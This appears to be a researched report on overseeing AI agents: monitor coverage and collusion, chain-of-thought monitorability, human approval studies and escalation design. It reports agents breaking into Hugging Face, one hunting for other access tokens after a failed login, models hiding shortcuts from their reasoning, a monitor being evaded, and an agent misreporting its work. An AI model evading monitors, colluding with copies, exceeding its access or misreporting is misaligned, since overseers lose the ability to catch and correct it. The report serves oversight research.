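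By OpenAI's figure, less than 0.1% of coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local set-ups. Out of 20 million trajectories, that could be up to 20,000, and the unusual set-ups may be the riskier ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in tests that the monitor did not cover. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that METR estimates the monitor covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic up to 21 July, though that may be a broader category than coding work.

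The response can also be slow even when the alert is fast. In a case that Rein links to, an agent contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI's monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began.

### Should a model monitor its own kind?

OpenAI used its latest model as the monitor, so it sometimes monitored agents built on the same model. Some readers of the company's account objected that this defeats the purpose. They argued that a company monitors its agents because it doesn't fully trust the model, and that a model that had begun to scheme might also fail to report its own copies.

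An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that this was a concern and said the company should watch for collusion. He still thought the most capable models should do most of the monitoring for now, and said that several different monitors, including older models, examine every trajectory. He also said the misbehaviour seen so far was mainly an obsession with completing the task. This is a good answer for now, because a monitor has no motive to cover for an agent that is merely overeager, but it would be weaker if scheming became likely.

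Using several monitors helps more when they miss different cases. If two monitors each miss 20% of bad sessions independently, only 4% will get past both. If they share the same blind spots, close to 20% will. Older models from the same company probably share some blind spots with the newest one, because their training overlaps. A model from another company would be more independent, but that company would then be handling a competitor's internal code. The shop has an easier choice, because it can buy its agent from one company and its monitor from another.

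### Actions or reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this as well as the tool calls. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In the shop's log, for example, ten identical refund requests could come from an agent confused by error messages or from one that a customer has manipulated, and a monitor could not tell which from the calls alone. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives some support from outside testing, reporting that a tester got past Anthropic's monitors but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also read the working notes.

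Auto mode's classifier, by contrast, does not read the agent's explanations. Either choice can be right, depending on when the check happens. A live check decides whether an action is permitted, and the agent's opinion is of little help with that. A later reviewer also needs to understand what the agent was trying to do, so its explanations are useful. The reviewer must still compare them with what the agent did, because they can mislead, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors.

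A developer can also make the reasoning less informative by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while those it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working.

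Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who finds misbehaviour wants to train it away, but training against the monitor's verdicts may teach the model to evade the monitor instead. When Anthropic added a monitoring classifier to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

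Reasoning may become less useful to monitors even without such mistakes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model works out a plan without writing it down, a monitor can judge only the model's actions.

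Lindsey's team therefore works on reading a model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes between receiving a prompt and producing a word. Some of the team's tools translate this activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for caution is that these translations are hard to verify. An investigator can check an agent's claim about a refund against the bank's record, but has no independent record of what a model was thinking.

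A shop that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity, so only the provider could run a monitor that relies on it. The shop's best evidence is still its list of refunds and its bank statement.

### What an outside reviewer could see

Companies that publish figures about their monitoring also choose which failures to publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, it could compare the public version with a fuller one. In that report, which covers February to July 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is notes.

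In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also concluded that the monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

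They could reach that conclusion because they worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company removed before publication. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review the draft, and that the model objected that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents.

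Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had more access at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks with the monitor's code and settings. They found several new weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

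More access does not always mean that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on a different subject, rests on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

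## Do human approvals catch dangerous actions?

Companies usually ask a person to approve actions that seem too serious to leave to software. The agent shows an approval prompt describing one proposed action, then waits for someone to allow or refuse it. The shop could require an employee to approve every refund. That might have stopped the ten kettle refunds, depending on what the prompt showed and how closely the employee was still reading by the tenth.

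### The case for a person

A person often knows things that are not in the agent's record. The shop's manager may remember that the customer phoned yesterday to say the kettle works after all. Most of the oversteps in Yang and colleagues' study of vague requests broke limits that the person making the request would have known but the agent could not have. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, also found that people's idea of a correct result changed as they watched an agent work. For this reason, the researchers expect human review to remain necessary even as models improve.

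A company can also hold a person responsible. IMDA considers the organisations deploying agents and the people overseeing them to remain accountable for what the agents do. An employee who may have to explain a bad refund to her manager has a reason to check refunds closely.

The strongest safety argument for human approval is that people and models may make different mistakes. If they do, few dangerous actions would get past both, as with two independent monitors, and even a mediocre reviewer would be well worth having.

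### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

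The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
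|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, so adding the person would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers did even worse on the commands that mattered most, the 116 that the classifier missed. They refused 6 of these (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap, but a few hard commands shown many times could, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people catch what a model misses.

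Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main problem. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, which could account for some of it.

### How far the result applies

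The testers had nothing to lose, and programmers might read more carefully if a command could delete their own work. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

The study also removed the person's main advantage, private knowledge of what the project's owner wants, because the testers were working on a stranger's project. The text of the command was enough to show the danger, and a model does well under those conditions. The results could be very different if the requests were vague and the people who made them reviewed the commands. Anthropic, which was making the case for its own product, also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused.

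Two smaller experiments found higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. The table shows results for the groups that saw an ordinary prompt for every action.

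| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Yan's figure probably understates how well people did. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Excluding that action raises the refusal rate to 68%.

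People seem to catch a far larger share of bad requests when those requests are common, though the studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. This is a concern for real approvals, where hundreds of harmless requests may separate one dangerous request from the next. The shop's staff would have one advantage over the testers, because "refund order 112, $40" is much easier to understand than an operating system command.

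### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic says that 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on Anthropic's usage data, says that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these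 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by, with some reports in both groups.

Developers who know about the risks of AI agents don't seem to check their actions more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This difference remained when the researchers controlled for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Training that only warns staff of the risks is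 therefore unlikely to be enough.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged, and Anthropic doesn't say how often they flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.63 manual sessions and 0.72 auto mode sessions per 10,000, making manual approval slightly safer.

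### Why people stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a usually reliable machine proposes. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering too many prompts. Both ideas are older than AI agents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites Mackworth's finding that people watching for rare signals notice fewer of them over time, and the "cry-wolf effect", in which repeated false alarms slow people's responses to real ones. Approval prompts create both problems, because reviewers must watch for rare dangerous actions and nearly every prompt is a false alarm.

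There is evidence of something similar in people who review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers on public software projects through 11,429 reviews. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

The data are consistent with reviewers paying less attention over time, but they don't prove it. The reviewers may have learned that the agents were good, or the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't rule out either explanation, and fewer comments might be a sensible response to better work. But a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which suggests that improvement in the agents isn't the whole explanation. Nor had the reviewers become more lenient in general,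 because approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Would fewer prompts help?

The most popular remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a check that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day may well be less safe than one that sends five, because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Users also want fewer prompts. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted checkpoints partway through a task, and one said he would rather do the work himself than check every step.

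However, there is little evidence that people review actions more carefully when they get fewer prompts. For a second group in Yan's study, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to review, including all seven that went too far. This group refused 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the 59.6% refused by the group that reviewed all 18 actions.

People in a third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked about 40% of the bad actions. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan didn't test this. Some of the group also joined in a later, non-randomised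 round of recruitment.

These sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts may help more over a working day. But Anthropic's figures suggest a limit to the benefit, because even if fatigue caused the whole fall from 17% to 5%, removing it would only have brought the testers back to 17%. Fewer prompts would still save time and give users less reason to turn the checks off.

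### Approving a plan

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and it describes the whole task in ordinary language. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan instead of only accepting or refusing it.

The 39% shows that people read plans, but not that they find dangers in them. A programmer may reject a plan just because she prefers a different design. Other evidence is less encouraging. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, cite a coding system whose engineers approved 82% of plans. Of the ten software practitioners they interviewed, six skimmed or rushed their reviews, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Some did so because they expected to inspect the result or could reverse it, which the shop couldn't rely on for a payment.

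Felder and colleagues then built a review tool that separates a plan into assumptions, decisions and tests of success, and lets the user challenge each one. Sixteen developers tried it alongside the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With the new tool, they concentrated more on what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control, but took longer. The researchers did not plant dangerous steps, so the study can't show whether the developers would have caught any.

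An agent may also depart from a plan after a person has approved it, so plans work best when a fixed rule enforces them. Suppose the shop recalls a kettle, and its agent proposes to refund 300 customers $40 each, $12,000 in total. A manager could understand and approve this as a single decision, but she would stop reading if she had to approve each refund separately. Once she approved the plan, the shop's policy engine could allow one $40 refund on each listed order and nothing else.

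### Showing what an action will do

Many approval prompts don't contain the information a reviewer needs. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

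They tested four versions of the prompt, with 20 people using each.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

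Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, organising the same facts around their consequence, may also have helped, but with so few people the true effect could range from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to about 4 points more.

Better prompts also have a downside that depends on how rare bad requests are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and reviewers behave as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the statement of effects would lead them to stop about three more bad requests, but also to refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. That is worthwhile for emails to the whole customer list, but not for $8 delivery charges.

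Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, a database backup, CodeBuddy tells the user that the original data will not change. IMDA doesn't report whether these explanations improve users' decisions, and clearer displays don't always make users more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that sets out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

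Who writes the explanation also matters. In an earlier test by the same researchers, an agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by building their statements from a record of the agent's actions instead of its own account. For the tenth kettle refund, the shop's gateway could add "This order has already had nine refunds, $360 in total," which a tired employee would probably notice.

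### Measuring whether reviewers are paying attention

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A very low rejection rate or very short response times may mean that reviewers are approving actions without reading them.

Refusal rates and review times are both easy to misread. Suppose staff decide on 1,000 refunds a month, 10 of them bad. A perfect reviewer refuses 1% of the requests, but someone who refuses 10 at random has the same rate and probably catches none of the bad ones. A longer wait doesn't necessarily mean a more careful review either. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became rarer, most likely because requests spent longer in a queue. A company should therefore measure how long a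 reviewer has the request open rather than how long the agent waits for an answer.

A company can measure a reviewer's attention directly by inserting a request that it knows to be bad, making sure that approving it does nothing, and recording the answer, as Anthropic did. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 such requests, the best estimate of her catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, so the company needs more tests before it judges her. The tests also need clear answers, because reviewers can disagree about what is risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

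Asking reviewers how confident they are does not reliably reveal what they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. In 79% of the cases where the programmers missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The same experiment suggests that feedback can improve attention, though perhaps only briefly. The programmers fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their first-round results, though practice may explain part of the gain. Obvious failures had a short-lived effect. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These counts are very small, and the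 programmers were reviewing code, not approving actions. If the pattern holds, test prompts would have to be frequent to keep people alert.

### Better review or less of it?

Some researchers conclude from results like these that companies should fix human review before they replace it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers tell users to supervise agents but give them almost none of the means to do it. On this view, Anthropic's experiment shows that interrupting people's work with a bare prompt is a bad way to get their review. The paper recommends test prompts, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

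They argue that better explanations, the usual answer, won't solve the problem because a tired person won't read them either. They also reject the claim that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives someone results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way.

The paper also warns of a longer-term danger if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train agents. Careless approvals would then reward requests that are easy to approve without scrutiny, so review would get harder as reviewers got worse. This is plausible, but the paper gives no evidence that it has happened.

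Hossain and colleagues' results support part of the argument, since people given a fuller prompt approved fewer than half as many bad requests. But even with the best version of the prompt, people approved about one in four bad requests, in a test where half the requests were bad. There is less evidence for the organisational remedies, at least for supervising agents. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is a three-month study of tutors who reviewed AI conversations. A filter that let the tutors choose where to focus made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference.

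Mitchell and colleagues concede that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of paying attention. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

The evidence favours using both human review and automated checks, each for the work it does better. A classifier can judge a thousand routine actions without fatigue. Human reviewers are more useful for a few decisions that depend on information the model lacks, provided they have the time and the facts. Their incentives also matter. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval and dropping company targets that reward speed over scrutiny. If a shop pays its staff by the number of complaints they close, it should ask someone else to approve the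 refunds.

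## When should an agent stop and hand over to a person?

If staff can give real attention to only a few decisions, the shop has to settle which ones reach them, what the agent does while it waits, and what happens if nobody answers. The rules for this make up an escalation path.

### What should trigger a handover

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) recommends matching oversight to the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that picks and combines its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer watching than one with a few fixed tools. Affordances overlap with autonomy but aren't the same, since a company can require approval for every step that even the most flexible agent takes.

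Like the ranking by reach and reversibility, this scale puts refunds and emails above rescheduled deliveries. It also takes account of legal liability, which a careless message can create, but not of amounts, so an $8 refund and a $400 one come out the same. The shop could hand over to a person in five situations:

- A refund exceeds $200.
- An email would go to more than one customer.
- The agent proposes something unusual for its job. IMDA gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median.
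- The gateway has blocked the agent, or a tool has returned an error, several times in a row.
- Instructions conflict, for instance when the refund policy allows returns for 30 days but a manager's recall notice allows 60.

A limit of three errors on one order would have stopped the kettle refunds at $120 instead of $400.

Auto mode hands back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a well-behaved agent will be blocked twenty times in about 5,000 calls, so reaching that limit may only mean that the task was long. Three false blocks in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries if they were independent. They aren't fully independent, because an agent that retries a legitimate action may be wrongly blocked again for the same reason, but three blocks in a row are still much better evidence that something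 is wrong than twenty in a session.

Tencent's CodeBuddy sets its triggers by type of action. IMDA lists the defaults:

| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Read a file | No approval |
| Edit a file | Approval, which lasts for the session |
| Run a system command | Approval, which can become permanent for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the network | Approval |
| Use an outside tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a check when the user first connects the tool's server |

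Users and organisations can loosen these defaults for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems. Permanent approvals save the most time but are the riskiest, because one decision covers commands that nobody has seen yet. CodeBuddy therefore asks for approval again if an approved command looks suspicious, for example when a familiar request for documentation includes an extra instruction to write a file. The shop should be at least as careful, because a standing approval for "refunds on order 112" would have allowed all ten.

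### Seven ways to intervene

Stopping an agent can mean several different things, and the mildest one that deals with the problem usually costs customers least.

| Response | What happens at the shop | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the customer which of her two orders she means | Information is missing |
| Hold one action | A $400 refund waits for approval while the agent answers her other questions | The action needs more authority than the agent has |
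| Continue by a safer route | The gateway blocks an email to all customers, and the agent writes only to the one who complained | A harmless alternative exists |
| Pause the task | The agent stops work on order 112 but goes on serving other customers | Something is wrong with this task |
| Withdraw credentials | The payment system stops accepting the agent's key, though the agent can still look up orders | One tool is unsafe in every task |
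| Shut down | The shop ends every running copy of the agent | Nobody knows how far the problem extends |
| Undo | Staff cancel a wrong booking or ask for money back | The action has already taken effect |

IMDA advises companies to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, and serious ones may require halting the agent until a person has assessed them. For a catastrophic malfunction, IMDA suggests terminating the agent and using a fallback. The shop's fallback might be a phone line and staff who still know how to issue a refund by hand.

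When auto mode sends an agent to look for a safer route, it also instructs the agent not to work around the block. A safer route achieves less, or achieves the same result with permissions the agent already has. The distinction matters because an agent may treat any obstacle as a problem to solve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent whose login failed began searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. An agent that needs a new credential to continue should ask a person for it.

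### One refund from hold to decision

Suppose a customer returns a $400 coffee machine and the agent proposes a refund at 14:00. Since this is above $200, the escalation path could work like this:

1. The gateway holds the call and stores the order, amount and customer, so that nobody can change them between the request and the decision.
2. It alerts the customer-service lead on duty. The agent tells the customer that a colleague is checking her refund, without promising that she will get it.
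3. The lead sees the proposed refund, the reason for the hold, the customer's message and any earlier refunds on the order. She can approve, refuse, change the amount or take over the conversation.
4. If she hasn't answered by 14:15, the alert also goes to her deputy.
5. If neither has answered by 14:30, the gateway refuses the call. The case joins a queue for staff, and the customer gets a message saying when to expect an answer.
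6. If the lead approves, the gateway runs its rules again before it pays, because another employee may have refunded the customer by phone in the meantime.

The half-hour limit suits a refund, but a change to a delivery that leaves in ten minutes needs a shorter one, and an email to every customer can wait until tomorrow. For especially high-risk decisions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before the person approves or rejects.

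Companies can easily send approval requests to the wrong person. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a customer-service email agent whose settings specify who must respond, what kind of response is needed, when to ask and through which channel. The approval request goes to whoever started the task. That works for an employee who wants help with an email, but when a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund, the customer started the task and would be approving her own refund.

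The same example uses a language model to decide when to ask, which here meant checking that the agent had written the email. An ordinary program could check that without ever misreading the log. Cheng and colleagues use fixed rules elsewhere, for payments above a limit and for email to addresses outside a trusted list. They present the design as an illustration and have not tested it in use.

### When nobody answers

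IMDA recommends denying an action by default when its approvers are unreachable, or when it is new and no approval policy covers it. When auto mode runs with no user to ask, it goes further and terminates the process once the agent reaches the limit on blocked actions.

Default denial, where an action is refused if nobody answers the request for approval, suits refunds because the shop can still pay a late refund but may never recover a wrong one. In urgent cases, though, refusal can be dangerous. Suppose a customer reports at 16:50 that her parcel is going to her violent ex-husband's address, and the van leaves at 17:00. If a change of address needs approval and nobody answers, default denial delivers a parcel with her name on it to his address. For urgent cases, the shop should authorise a fallback in advance, such as holding the parcel at the depot, which harms almost nobody if the report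 turns out to be false.

Any employee should be able to pause an agent, because an unnecessary pause does little harm, but only someone who can establish what went wrong should be able to resume it. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July, its agents were back on the internet within a day. Software can enforce this difference in authority. For instance, *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes an agent platform with four levels of authority, from ordinary user to system administrator. The platform also tightens its checks when an agent repeatedly comes close to breaking a rule. Tests showed that the software works as designed, but not that it prevents harm.

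### How many cases can staff handle?

Suppose the shop has grown and its agents now take 100,000 actions a day. If 0.5% of these go to a person, staff have 500 cases to review each day, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each. If one employee can review carefully for five hours a day, the shop needs five reviewers, and it has no cover when one is ill.

Halving the share of actions that go to staff, to 0.25%, would halve the work to 12.5 hours. Halving the dollar threshold would increase the work, by an amount that depends on how many refunds fall just under the old limit. Assume for simplicity that every case is a refund, and that the sizes are distributed as follows:

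| Staff review refunds above | Cases a day | Hours of work | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| $200 | 500 | 25 | 5 |
| $100 | 1,250 | 62.5 | 13 |

Lowering the threshold from $200 to $100 adds 750 cases and 37.5 hours of review a day. If reviewers cost $25 an hour, the shop would pay about $940 more a day. If these refunds average $140, 1% of them are undeserved and reviewers catch half of those, the extra reviews would save $525 a day, so the lower threshold would lose money. It would break even if about 1.8% of the refunds were undeserved. That figure would be higher if reviewers caught fewer than half of the undeserved refunds, as often happens. This calculation works only for financial losses, and the shop could reasonably spend more to avoid emailing a customer's address to a stranger.

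Averages also hide busy periods. Five reviewers can clear 50 cases in half an hour. If a courier strike produces 200 cases at once, each with a 30-minute limit, 150 will expire and be refused by default without anyone reading them. The shop would need longer limits, extra staff on call or a way to decide similar cases together.

A classifier's false alarms can easily use up this capacity. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would block about 400 harmless actions a day, and sending each one to staff would take 20 of the 25 hours. This is a strong reason to let the agent try a safer route before it interrupts anyone.

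Making actions less dangerous can also reduce the number of cases that need a person's approval. IMDA reports that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, let programmers run their coding agents in sandboxes, where the agents can execute some commands without constantly seeking approval. Partnership on AI warns that automated monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

### Why stopping halfway can do harm

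To move a delivery from Tuesday to Friday, the shop's agent might cancel the Tuesday slot and then book the Friday one. If someone stops the agent between the two steps, the customer has no delivery.

Stopping a longer task partway can leave more to sort out. Suppose an agent is refunding 300 customers for a recalled kettle and a manager stops it after 120. If the agent later restarts from the top of the list to reach the other 180, it will pay the first 120 twice, at a cost of $4,800. To prevent this, the gateway can attach a reference to each refund, based on the order and the recall, and the payment system can refuse any reference it has already paid. The reference must stay the same when the agent retries, because the payment system would treat a new reference as a new refund.

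Staged execution means dividing a task into steps so that stopping between them does little damage. The agent does the reversible work first and passes a check before each step it can't undo. For the delivery, it would book the Friday slot before giving up the Tuesday one. For the recall, it could prepare the whole list, pay ten customers, then wait while the shop checks those payments against the bank's record. An error found at that point affects $400 of payments instead of $12,000.

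After an action has taken effect, the shop can sometimes offset it with a compensating action, such as rebooking the Tuesday slot or emailing a correction. It should choose a compensating action for each tool in advance and find out when that action stops working. Partnership on AI describes actions taken through another company's system as conditionally reversible. The courier's bookings are an example, because the shop can recover the old slot only until another customer takes it. Some harm, such as the disclosure of a customer's address, can't be offset this way.

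The agent that caused the problem should not carry out the repair unsupervised. The false payment errors that misled it may mislead it again while it tries to recover the money. Compensating actions need the same checks as any others, even though people will be in a hurry.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented example of automated actions happening too fast for the people in charge to control is the case of Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. A hurried repair made the problem worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

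Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares traded so that it could stop when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never tested whether the old code still worked without it.

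When the market opened on 1 August, new orders activated the old code, and the eighth server kept trading. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information. This is the same fault as in the ten kettle refunds. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, and lost over $460 million.

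From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and described the error. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before it cost anything. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen showed neither the limit nor an alert, so anyone watching had to know the limit already. Engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to malfunction too.

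The SEC concluded that Knight's engineers needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market." If Knight had required them to disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault, their failed repair would have done no further damage.

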